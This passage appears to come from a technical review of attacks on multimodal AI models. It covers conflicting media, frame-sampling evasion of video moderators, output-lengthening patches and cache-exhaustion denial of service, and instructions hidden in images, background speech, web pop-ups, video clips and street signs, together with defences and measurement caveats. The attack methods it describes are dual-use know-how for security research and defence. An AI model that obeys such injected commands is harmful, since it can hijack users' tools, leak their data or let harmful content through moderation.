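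Some newer models cope much better with contradictions. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on combinations of video, audio, images and text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of all questions correctly, compared with 89% for people and 44% for Qwen3-Omni. It scored between 65% and 90% on the questions that involve contradictions, depending on the combination of media, and between 51% and 74% on those that required it to combine consistent evidence, so its shortfall against people doesn't come mainly from conflicts. The models did worst, averaging 33%, on a task where a video shows what caused an event but the soundtrack includes a confident claim that something else did. Another Gemini model wrote the questions and Qwen3-Omni judged many of the answers, so small differences between models shouldn't be given much weight.

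### When does following the text become a security failure?

Whether text dominance is an error depends on the task. If a user types a correction to a badly recorded voice message, for example, the model should follow the text. Billa told the models to trust the audio, and Chen and colleagues asked specifically about the picture or the sound, so both tests had a right answer. Piao and colleagues made all three sources equally credible and treated reporting the conflict as the right response. Cho and colleagues used an even split between text and audio as a neutral reference, but users wouldn't necessarily want an even split.

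It is also reasonable for a model to rely less on poor evidence. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, gave Qwen3-VL images with text that contradicted them. The model gave the answer supported by the image 47% of the time and the one supported by the text 42%. As they blurred the image, the model shifted towards the text by more than the blur justified. With the heaviest blur, it could still answer 65% of the questions correctly from the image alone, but it followed the image in only 3% of the conflicts.

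Most contradiction benchmarks use soundtracks swapped or words changed more or less at random, and report the model's average performance without including an attacker. A real attacker would choose the most convincing lie, put it in the channel the model relies on most and perhaps try several versions, so an average could understate the risk. It could also overstate the risk, because the attacker may not control that channel. For example, someone who uploads a video can change its soundtrack and subtitles but usually can't put a false caption directly before another user's question.

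Plain accuracy is a particularly poor measure of an attack because it counts every wrong answer equally. An attacker who wants a model to report a cooking lesson fails if it reports a football match instead. The text dominance ratio, and Wang and colleagues' measure of how often a model repeats the voice's claim, are closer to an attack success rate because they count only the planted answer. Cao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a security test. Its attacker is an uploader who wants an automated moderator to answer "no", and the researchers count how often it does. But a platform may have other checks besides the video model, so the omission rate isn't the rate at which harmful videos would get through.

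### Sampling more frames and checking them separately

A sampler needs to take frames no more than d/k seconds apart to guarantee k frames from a d-second clip. One frame every four seconds guarantees at least one from a four-second clip. One frame per second gives about four, but uses four times as many visual tokens. Denser sampling doesn't change the proportion of harmful frames, because a four-second harmful clip is still 3.3% of a two-minute video. If the model overlooks harmful frames because harmless ones outnumber them, adding more of both may help less than expected.

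Query-guided sampling raises the proportion, but the service has to decode and score a much larger pool of frames. In the follow-up by Cao and colleagues, the sampler kept 32 frames from a pool of roughly 60 to 130. An attacker can also target the scoring. The researchers added faint noise that made harmful frames look irrelevant, which pushed the omission rate back up to between 84% and 97%. Shrinking the video to 360p before sampling cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 46% in one test, but it also removed detail. The researchers suggest checking a random sample of the discarded frames and using different underlying models for the harm filter and the frame scorer.

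Another option is to run a harm detector on each frame separately and raise an alarm if any frame scores high enough. This avoids the averaging problem, but false alarms accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 600 frames is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors will tend to cluster, and the rate per video should be lower in practice. An operator can also require two flagged frames in a row, provided frames are sampled often enough to get two from a short clip.

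Checking frames separately can't find harm that is visible only in motion. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of filters for AI-generated video, people judged single frames from clips whose harm appeared only in the sequence. They would have blocked 5.4% of those frames and 4.6% of harmless control frames, a difference that could easily be chance. A moderator therefore also needs a model that analyses several frames together.

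Filters that clean up individual frames are a poor substitute for these measures. Zhu and colleagues tried eleven of them on videos that five models had already missed, and most combinations recovered fewer than 10% of the cases. One filter helped a 32-billion-parameter model recognise 42% of the pornographic insets it had missed, but only 5% of the violent ones. Most such filters are designed to detect subtle changes to a frame's pixels. They can't restore a frame that the sampler skipped, and ordinary footage that is plainly visible contains no such changes for them to correct.

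### Making models handle contradictions

The easiest defence against contradictions is a better prompt, but its effects are hard to predict. Billa tried several prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Japanese. Telling the model that the transcript was deliberately corrupted cut the text dominance ratio from 19.0% to 3.8%, and telling it to completely ignore the transcript cut the ratio to 7.9%. Asking it to transcribe the audio first raised the ratio to 33%. Most transcripts are not corrupted, so the most effective wording may make the model ignore a good one.

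Wang and colleagues found that a warning about false spoken claims raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on contradictory recordings from 39.8% to 59.3%, but barely changed Step-Audio-2-mini's. On a different task, an instruction to rely on the background sounds reduced Step-Audio's accuracy from 78.9% to 55.5%. The warning about false claims made MOSS-Audio follow the false voice much less often but did not improve its accuracy, because the model had only started answering "no" more often. A tester who measured only how often the model followed the voice would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

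For speech, a service can use a separate recogniser and give the language model two labelled texts, as in Billa's comparison. This nearly eliminated text dominance, but without conflict, Gemini was 93.9% accurate from the recogniser's transcript and 97.2% accurate from the recording. A transcript also leaves out most of what isn't speech.

Developers who can retrain a model can also try fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on matched and swapped clips, which raised its accuracy on questions about sound from 25.2% to 79.8% when the clip had the wrong soundtrack. The training clips were of the same kind as the test clips, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds. The fine-tuned model still answered only 28.6% of sound questions correctly when given false captions, and it did worse than the original on sound questions followed by 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

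Other methods change how the model runs without retraining it. Cho and colleagues copied audio information from late layers of the network back into earlier ones, which raised the share of answers following the audio from 35% to 46%. Piao and colleagues adjusted Gemma 4's word choices by comparing its predictions with and without the image and text. In the version where every source was a statement, the share of answers acknowledging the conflict rose from 7% to 39%. The method needs a second pass through the model and also made Gemma 4 follow the text somewhat more often. Pan and colleagues adjust the model's attention towards whichever source the operator has chosen to trust, which is useful only if the operator knows in advance which source that should be. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, so customers of closed services can't use them.

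When sources conflict and there is no good reason to trust one over another, the model should report the conflict. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tested this with 1,289 images whose captions contain one error. In the multiple-choice version, one option said that the information conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 88% of the time and GPT-5 87%, while smaller models from the same two companies chose it only 8% and 14% of the time. Piao and colleagues left this option out because it gives the model a strong hint, and Gemini 3 Flash acknowledged the conflict in at most 12% of its answers. The two studies used different models and media, so the hint may not explain the whole difference, but testers should ask the question both with and without that option.

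Every test pair in *CLASH* contains a contradiction, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect score. A fair test also needs consistent pairs, to measure false alarms, and ordinary videos whose sound and picture differ for innocent reasons, such as dubbed films, music videos and news reports with a voice-over. If a service sends each reported conflict to a human reviewer, those videos will determine much of the cost.

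## Experiments on inputs that make models run too long

Some attackers design inputs to make a model take too long to answer, regardless of what the answer is. Researchers call these energy-latency attacks because they increase both the electricity the model uses and the delay before it finishes. The attacks exhaust resources during generation, so the file can be small, short and valid.

### Why long answers cost more

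Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, divide a language model's work into two stages. The model first processes the whole input in one pass. It then needs another pass for each token it writes, until it produces the end token or reaches the operator's cap. The total time is therefore roughly

time to process the input + output tokens × time per token.

In the VidDoS experiment by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL normally took 0.16 seconds to give a two-token answer on one set of driving videos. Under attack, it wrote 395 tokens on average and took 15.57 seconds, or about 39 milliseconds for each extra token. At that rate, an 8,192-token answer would take more than five minutes.

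A small drop in the probability of the end token can make answers much longer. If that probability were a constant p at every step, the average answer would be 1/p tokens long, so lowering p from 5% to 0.2% would lengthen it from 20 tokens to 500. In a real model the probability changes from token to token, but the attacks exploit the same effect.

### From sponge examples to video

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 with sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network do as much computation as possible. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that sponge examples increased the resources needed to run language models about 30-fold and delayed one translation service's reply from a millisecond to six seconds. The survey also mentions a later study that couldn't reproduce the original results.

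In 2022, the NICGSlowDown attack made image-captioning models write longer captions by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024) applied the approach to models that answer questions about pictures. Four models' answers about the altered photographs averaged 140 to 321 tokens, and Gu and colleagues reported an average increase of about eightfold.

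Video is harder to attack in this way because the model skips most frames and condenses the rest, and an attacker trying to disrupt a live stream has no time to compute a new alteration for every frame. VidDoS, published in March 2026, avoids both problems with a single patch that the attacker computes in advance and puts in the same place in every frame.

### How Tang and colleagues made the patch

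The patch is a small square of pixels, 96 by 96 by default, in the bottom-right corner of the picture. Tang and colleagues added it to a set of training videos and adjusted its pixels to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = T + a·F + b·S

T is small when the model is likely to write a long, repetitive text the researchers chose, and the first few tokens of that text count most. F is the probability that the answer begins with "Yes", "No" or the end token. S grows with the probability of the end token during the opening tokens. The constants a and b set how much F and S count. The researchers used the model's weights to lower the sum over many rounds of small adjustments.

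They also tested Qwen3-VL with parts of the formula removed. With T alone, answers averaged 58 tokens, compared with 173 for all three terms together. Removing S, the term that directly suppresses the end token, reduced the average only to 169, so it contributed very little. Once the patch gets the model past its usual "Yes" or "No" and into repetitive text, the model mostly continues by itself.

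Tang and colleagues argue that a patch survives a model's internal compression better than faint noise does. Many video models average the features of neighbouring areas and frames. Faint noise changes each area slightly and in different directions, so much of it cancels out. A patch replaces the original pixels, which concentrates a large change in a few tokens, and it is the same in every frame, so averaging over time doesn't weaken it. In their test, faint noise left Qwen3-VL's answers at two tokens. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because faint noise is also a weaker change to the input. Running both attacks on a model with the averaging turned off would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

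This compression happens inside the model and is unrelated to video codecs. Tang and colleagues don't report encoding a patched video in a lossy format such as H.264 and decoding it again, as an uploaded file would require. The patch is also clearly visible, although the paper describes the attack as inconspicuous.

### Token counts and delays

The researchers attacked three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. BDDX and D²-City contain driving videos, and VideoSimpleQA contains general videos with questions that the researchers rewrote to need only a yes or no answer. Each model always chose its most probable next token, and the researchers capped answers at 512 tokens. The last two columns give the ratio in the paper and the ratio of the two average lengths.

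| Dataset | Model | Normal tokens | Tokens with patch | Normal time | Time with patch | Reported ratio | Ratio of averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.4 | 333.5 | 1.12 s | 9.38 s | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 394.6 | 0.16 s | 15.57 s | 197.3 | 197.3 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 | 411.5 | 0.38 s | 11.47 s | 205.7 | 205.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89.4 | 352.2 | 2.72 s | 9.69 s | 6.5 | 3.9 |
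| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 29.0 | 169.6 | 1.22 s | 6.86 s | 30.6 | 5.9 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 30.7 | 462.6 | 1.05 s | 12.67 s | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.0 | 163.8 | 0.70 s | 4.90 s | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 254.8 | 0.73 s | 10.66 s | 127.4 | 127.4 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2.0 | 233.6 | 0.38 s | 6.64 s | 116.8 | 116.8 |

For comparison, Tang and colleagues tried random noise and adapted versions of Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown. On the driving videos, none of these added more than about five tokens to the average answer. The comparison on VideoSimpleQA is less reliable. The delays listed for random noise on Qwen3-VL imply a normal time of 3.65 seconds, about three times the 1.22 seconds in the table, so the two attacks may not have run on the same videos.

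### What "205 times" means

The paper's headline figure, an expansion of more than 205 times, comes from Video-LLaVA's two-token answers on BDDX. Because output was capped at 512 tokens, the ratio for a two-token answer can't exceed 256. A 64-token cap would have limited it to 32, and a normal answer of 300 tokens, such as a summary, would have limited it to 1.7 under the original cap. The ratio therefore depends as much on the question and the cap as on the patch.

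The reported 67 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video on BDDX also doesn't match the growth in average answer length, which rose about 12-fold, from 28.4 to 333.5 tokens. Averaging the ratios for individual videos can produce a figure of 67. Suppose the model normally gives two-token answers for three videos and 44-token answers for five others, and the patch lengthens all eight to 334 tokens. The ratios are 167 for the first three and 7.6 for the rest, so they average 67, with nearly all of that coming from the three shortest answers. The average length, however, rises only from 28 to 334 tokens.

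This measure can be misleading. On the same model and videos, random noise raised the average length by only three tokens but gave a ratio of 5.15. The ratio of the averages and the token counts are more useful for estimating a server's load.

The paper also reports that latency rose more than 15 times, but that figure appears to be the increase in seconds. For Qwen3-VL on BDDX, the patch added 15.41 seconds, raising latency from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, about 97 times the original.

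The paper's results for Qwen3-VL on BDDX also vary between tests. The output is 395 tokens in the main comparison and 173 with the default settings in the test that removed parts of the formula, and it starts at 487 in the test of different sampling temperatures. The paper doesn't explain the differences. All three figures are far above the normal two tokens, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

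Even a reliable ratio for the model can't be applied directly to a whole service. Gu and colleagues give a simple formula. If an attack makes one step A times slower, and that step normally takes a fraction f of the total time, the whole request becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. Suppose a service spends 40 seconds decoding and transcribing a video and 2 seconds writing the summary. A tenfold increase in writing time raises the total from 42 to 60 seconds, or by 43%.

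### The driving simulation

Tang and colleagues simulated a car that regularly queries a video model about whether the driver needs to take over. They allowed 2.72 seconds for the driver to regain control, and assumed that the system can't start one answer until it has finished the last, so delays accumulate. If the car sent a query every five seconds and each answer took 15.6 seconds, the third answer would arrive almost 37 seconds after its query.

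The simulation involved no real car or driver, and its design overstates the danger. A system that needs only a yes or no could stop the model after ten tokens, which would take Qwen3-VL less than half a second, and it could discard old questions. But the patch stops the model from starting with "Yes" or "No", so even with a short cap the car would quickly receive useless text. The car would still need a safe response to a missing answer.

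### Do the patches work on closed models?

Tang and colleagues didn't test their patches on closed models. Even switching to different videos could make a patch fail. One trained on BDDX made LLaVA-NeXT-Video generate 487 tokens on D²-City, another set of driving videos, but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA, fewer than the model's normal 89.

Attacks developed on one model can be much weaker on another. According to Gu and colleagues, text prompts from an attack called Engorgio made answers roughly 2 to 13 times longer when the attacker had the model's weights. Prompts developed on a base model made the answers of its fine-tuned versions only about 1.5 to 2.5 times longer. For still images, *VLMInferSlow* (2025) found that methods designed for white-box attacks were unreliable without access to the target model, and that some inputs shortened the answers.

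An attacker can also search for a patch on the closed model itself. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered up to 5% of an image with small patches, kept those that drew the longest answers, and varied them to draw even longer answers. They then made the patches fainter while keeping the answers long. The search needed only the length of each answer and took at most 500 queries to each commercial service.

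| Model | Increase in answer length | Time compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 81.5% | 2.25× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 1.82× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.6% | 2.29× |

These increases are much smaller than those for VidDoS, partly because a picture description is normally longer than a yes or no. The extra tokens don't fully explain the delays. Claude wrote 1.38 times as many tokens but took 2.29 times as long, and a customer can't tell how much of the added delay came from the network or from other users' requests.

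Larger models were harder to attack. Within 500 queries, Xing and colleagues made a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reach its output cap for 92% of images, but a 32-billion-parameter version for only 36%. The VidDoS results may therefore not hold for larger models.

The search also costs money. If an attacker spends all 500 queries on one image and each costs as much as a normal request, they would have to reuse the image about 610 times on ChatGPT-5, or 1,330 times on Claude, before the extra tokens outnumbered those spent on the search. On a service that charges by the token, attackers also pay for the long answers they cause. A company pays instead when it lets the public upload files and covers the model's fees itself, or when its system collects the attacker's video automatically.

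### Would a patch survive filming?

No published experiment has shown a filmed patch prolonging a video model's answers. The nearest evidence comes from digital tests in which Xing and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blurring, random resizing and a reduction in colour detail to their attack images. These changes cut the increase in Qwen3-VL's answer length from 111% to between 45% and 68%, so the patches lost about half their effect. A camera would add changes in angle, distance, lighting and focus, all at once and differently in each frame.

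Patches designed for a goal other than long answers have fooled closed models. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes patches for driving scenes that made six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, report a stop sign that wasn't there. The paper attributes their success partly to their resemblance to the target object, and suggests that patches resembling random noise transfer less well. An instruction to keep writing has no obvious visual counterpart, so the same approach may not make models write long answers.

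Gu and colleagues report that projected light has caused delays of several seconds in driving systems that detect objects, but the attacker needed a projector at the scene. They also describe a wide gap between digital and physical results. A tester could measure any such gap for VidDoS by adding the patch digitally, then saving the video as H.264, filming the patch on a screen, and finally filming a printed copy. A patch of random colours would serve as a control at each step.

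### Slowing other users by filling the server's memory

A long answer delays the person who asked for it but may hardly affect anyone else. Modern serving software uses continuous batching, in which the server generates one token for each of many requests, then the next token for each, and admits a waiting request as soon as another finishes. A very long answer occupies one place in the batch while the other places continue to serve short requests. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. Even when attacks made up 50% to 75% of requests, other users waited only 3% to 6% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

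This protection fails when the server runs out of memory. The server stores intermediate results for every token of every running request in the KV cache. When the cache is full, vLLM stops admitting requests, and a large request at the front of the queue can hold up smaller ones that would fit. The server may also remove a running request to free memory, then redo its work later. The Fill and Squeeze attack by Wang, Fan and colleagues uses long answers to fill the cache, then sends smaller requests to keep it at the limit.

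Other users' average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with Gemma 3 12B, where the attacker's tokens would have cost about 67 cents. Short requests alone never filled the cache and caused no such delay. The attack used text prompts on one server with default settings, which include first-come, first-served admission and no per-user memory quota. An image or video that prolongs answers could presumably help fill the cache too, but the researchers didn't test one.

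The paper's claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving software is too strong. One of those attacks, which used no information about the server's memory, raised the average wait to 10.6 seconds with Gemma. Another caused longer waits than Fill and Squeeze did in tests on SGLang, a similar serving program. Li and colleagues found that as few as five malicious requests a minute could cut the throughput of a server with 16 AI processors to 1% of normal by using up its memory and computing capacity. These results agree once memory is considered, because long answers do little harm to other users until the cache fills up, and a great deal afterwards.

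A tester can look for this weakness without an adversarial patch. On an isolated copy of the service, the tester uses one account to request very long but harmless answers and another to send short questions and time the replies. If the second account's reply times suddenly jump, the cache has probably filled up.

### Limits on output, time and use

The most dependable defence is a hard cap on output tokens. Each token takes one generation step, so the cap also limits the computation used to write the answer. An instruction to be brief can't replace the cap, because the model may not follow it. The cap should suit the task, with perhaps ten tokens for a yes-or-no answer and several hundred for a summary. A cap that 99% of normal answers stay under will cut short the other 1%, probably answers about the longest or most complicated videos.

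Capping the number of tokens can partly protect other users from these attacks. In tests by Wang, Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 was limited to 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Fill and Squeeze didn't increase other users' wait for a first token, but later tokens took 54 milliseconds each instead of 32. The researchers object that such tight limits would rule out work on long documents and large collections of code.

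Operators can also stop answers that repeat themselves. In tests by Xing and colleagues, the share of repeated four-token sequences in InternVL3's answers rose from 8% to 66% under attack. A penalty on repetition shortened the attacked answers by 66% for InternVL3 and 45% for Qwen3-VL. But it also changed 51 of 100 InternVL3 answers to ordinary images and 94 of 100 Qwen3-VL answers, though not necessarily for the worse. Cutting off answers once they became too repetitive shortened attacked answers less, by 36% for InternVL3 and 27% for Qwen3-VL.

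A time limit covers delays that a token cap misses, such as a slow decoder, but it's less predictable for users. At 39 milliseconds per token, a ten-second limit allows about 250 tokens. If a busy server takes twice as long per token, the same limit allows half as many, and a legitimate summary may stop partway through. An attack that slows the server could therefore cause other people's requests to fail.

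Limiting the number of requests from each user is too weak by itself, because five requests a minute were enough to slow down one server. A budget for tokens or memory is better, but an attacker can spread the work over several accounts. A combined limit on all unidentified users prevents this, but it also blocks many legitimate requests. Gu and colleagues describe a test of such a limit on a system that sends difficult images from small devices to a shared server. During an attack from many accounts, the limit cut the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the server refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8% without the limit.

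If the server lets small requests pass a large one that doesn't fit in the cache, an attacker can no longer block everyone by filling the cache. Someone with a long video may then wait indefinitely while short requests go ahead, so the operator also needs to set a maximum wait. Adding hardware increases the memory an attacker has to fill. Spreading the model over eight graphics processors defeated Fill and Squeeze at the strength tested, but the operator has to pay for that capacity all the time.

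A cap on each answer may not be enough for a video service, because one upload can trigger many calls to the model. If a service captions every scene separately, with a cap of 512 tokens per caption, Double's video with 50,000 scenes could still produce 25.6 million tokens. The service therefore needs to limit the total tokens for each upload, and to decide whether to reject a video that exceeds the limit or summarise only part of it.

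## Experiments on instructions hidden in images, sound and video

A command in a file, unlike false text, can make a model abandon the user's question and do something else, such as call a tool. Researchers have measured how often this happens with pop-ups on web pages, background voices, clips inserted into videos and signs in the street.

### One sequence with no enforced boundary

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write a model's answer to a question about an image as

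output = D(E(question) ‖ V(image)),

where E turns the words of the question into vectors, V is the image encoder, D is the language model, and ‖ joins the two lists of vectors end to end. No part of the calculation stops a vector from the image from acting as a request.

Chat software adds markers to show where the developer's instructions, the user's message and a tool's output begin. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text and images they separate, so they can't enforce the boundary. An uploaded image often sits inside the user's message, and Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) put their images there when they tested commercial models in *Repeat-After-Me*. They expect the same image to work less well as a tool's output, because developers train models to give tools less authority than users, but they didn't test this.

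An instruction can reach the sequence through three kinds of carrier, which depend on different stages.

| Carrier | Stage | What has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable words in a picture or on screen | Selection and resizing, then encoding | The sampler keeps the frame, the letters stay legible and the encoder captures them |
| Speech, subtitles or metadata | Extraction | A recogniser or parser copies the words into the prompt |
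| Optimised pixels or sound | Encoding | The altered signal produces features that push the model towards the attacker's text |

Some models process speech directly through an encoder instead of reading a transcript. Users can miss instructions that the model receives. For example, a spoken command in a language the user doesn't know still reaches the model as speech. Researchers have also shown on commercial products that words hidden in an image can become legible only after the system shrinks the image.

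### From hidden pixels to readable words

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues first wrote instructions on images and added spoken ones to recordings, but the two open models they attacked, LLaVA and PandaGPT, didn't follow them. They then used the models' weights to adjust the pixels or sound samples until the model's most likely answer was text they had chosen. One altered recording made PandaGPT output a phishing message.

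In another version, the model stated the attacker's instruction as its first reply. Chat software feeds earlier replies back to the model with each new question, so the instruction also influenced later answers. But the user could see it in the first reply. The paper gives examples instead of success rates, and the researchers set no limit on how visible the changes to the file could be.

By 2026, the position had reversed. Chen and colleagues gave models 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question, and tried to make them call an unrelated tool. An attack succeeded only if the model called exactly the right tool, with exactly the right arguments, in the proper format. The table compares attacks that optimise pixels with one that adds a line of readable text at the top of the page.

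| Model | Best of three pixel attacks | Readable text, first attempt | Readable text, after a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 32% | 85% |

The pixel attacks were optimised on other models and had to transfer to the targets. One used three open models at once, with no limit on how visible the changes were, but never worked on any of the six models tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that an exact tool call is much harder to produce than a wrong label, since one incorrect token can spoil it. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes attackers as usually choosing between hidden changes with little control and visible words with precise control. Visible words are clearly the more serious threat so far for tool calls on closed models.

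Another language model rewrote the line after each failure, trying up to 1,600 versions per task and stopping when one worked. The 47% is therefore the share of tasks for which this search found a working image, and a single attempt would succeed much less often. An attacker can also search on one model and use the resulting images on another. Images optimised on Claude triggered the intended call in 20% of tasks on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

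### Commands played over a user's voice

A voice assistant can hear people other than its user. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays a recorded command nearby while the user is talking to an agent. The attacker doesn't control the phone, the model or the user's speech, and can't rely on perfect timing. The attacker can, however, disguise the command to suit the place and adjust the recording's volume and speed.

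The researchers prepared 200 pairs of commands, one harmless and one malicious, across eight settings ranging from smart homes to personal finance. They generated both voices with a speech program, disguised the malicious one in ten ways, mixed it with the harmless one and sent the result to 11 models with access to more than 50 simulated tools. An attack succeeded if the model's reply and tool-call record showed that it had carried out the malicious command instead of the user's request. A language model helped judge the results, which may have introduced some errors.

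The attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average. The table shows the average success rate of each disguise across the models, with and without CADV, a defence the researchers built.

| Disguise | No defence | With CADV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
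| Noise texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, following 69.1% of the malicious requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least, following 27.0%. But Flash-Lite completed only 42% of users' requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it may have resisted partly because it is bad at following spoken commands. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more sensitive to these attacks, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed 93.5% of ordinary requests and followed only 45.1% of the malicious ones.

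The attacks also did harm when they failed to hijack the models. Whispered commands succeeded in only 5.8% of runs, yet the share of users' requests completed fell from 76% to 23%. Counting only hijackings would therefore greatly understate the harm.

These figures come from sound files sent directly to the models, but the ultrasonic method relies on imperfections in a real microphone, so the researchers also played attacks through loudspeakers. At half a metre, average success fell from 69% with the loudspeaker straight ahead to 28% with it at a right angle. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances of two to five metres, but 12 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

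The researchers also attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone while 20 volunteers from their laboratory used it. The inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. When the attacks used dialect or foreign speech, people often noticed a voice but didn't understand the instruction. In a separate demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker.

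CADV separates the recording into two voices, checks whether they belong to different people and transcribes the quieter one. It blocks the request if a second person seems to be saying something meaningful. On Qwen3-Omni-Flash, CADV reduced the attacks' success more than either of two defences that only added warnings to the prompt. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. The researchers didn't test CADV against an attacker who clones the user's voice, which could defeat the comparison between speakers.

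### Pop-ups seen by web agents

A web agent operates a browser for its user, so if it follows an injected instruction, it can immediately click a button or download a file. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built test pages from screenshots of ten websites and gave the agent an ordinary task on each site, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television. The agent then saw a pop-up with a request to prove it was human, sign in or grant a permission. Clicking the button led to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a page requesting access.

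The experiment used two agents, both running Qwen3-VL-8B. The computer-use agent worked only from screenshots, while the browser-use agent also got a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each agent was tested three times on each of 180 pages, for 540 runs per agent. With no defence, the computer-use agent took the harmful action in 92.0% of runs and the browser-use agent in 89.3%.

Many people would click on these pop-ups too, because they look routine and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. The test is therefore close to ordinary phishing. The test also counts a sign-in attack as successful once the agent types anything into the form, even if it isn't a real password.

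An earlier benchmark, *VPI-Bench* (2025), used 306 cases on five platforms and reported attack success rates of up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents. Its pop-ups display the malicious request openly. When Zhang and colleagues tested defences against some of these pop-ups, several cut the success rate to nearly zero, but most of those did little against the routine-looking pop-ups.

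### A clip of text inserted into a video

In *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), Hong, Ma and colleagues inserted a clip of white text on a black background at an arbitrary point in each video. The text was an instruction to output a random string, while the user asked a normal question about the video. The test set comes from *ARGUS* (2025), which also proposes a defence. The table shows how often two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni followed the inserted instruction at least partly, and how often they answered the user correctly despite it.

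| Defence | 3B followed | 3B correct | 7B followed | 7B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.7% | 27.4% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 38.2% | 15.1% | 32.8% | 21.8% |
| Request to ignore injections | 29.4% | 20.5% | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| ARGUS | 0.8% | 36.8% | 0.6% | 36.9% |
| ERASE | 0.0% | 39.4% | 0.0% | 39.4% |

The undefended models answered about 38% of the questions correctly without an injection, so the questions were already hard for them. The warnings didn't help, and one doubled the rate for the larger model. ARGUS changes the model's internal activity as it runs, while ERASE, proposed by Hong and colleagues, retrains the model. During training, the model sees the video with the inserted clip and learns to give the same answer as a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the video with the clip blacked out.

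In the same study, the undefended models followed 5% to 9% of written instructions in images and 12% to 18% of spoken ones in recordings. These rates don't show that images are safer than video, because the injection format and the user's questions also differed.

Where the instruction appears may also matter. *FCMBench-Video* (2026) always puts the instruction in the last two seconds, so a high success rate on this benchmark may partly reflect a tendency to favour recent material. Asking models to reason before answering made some more resistant and others more vulnerable.

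### Signs in front of cameras

Smart glasses and robots pick up whatever text is around them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took photographs through smart glasses in more than 200 real places and tested 12 models. Their attacker doesn't know what the wearer will ask but can guess from the location. For example, someone near a staircase may well ask whether the way ahead is safe. The attacks tried to make the model refuse to help, give wrong directions, overlook a hazard, or describe people and events offensively or unfairly. They succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and up to 60% in real settings. Some of the signs used in the attacks had foreign-language or faint fluorescent text, which a wearer would be less likely to read.

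In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked vehicles using signs bearing written instructions. They optimised each sign's wording, colour, size and position over several images of a scene, so that it would also work from views they hadn't tried. The highest success rates in simulation were 95.5% for a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% for a driving system and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, success exceeded 87%. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew its system prompt.

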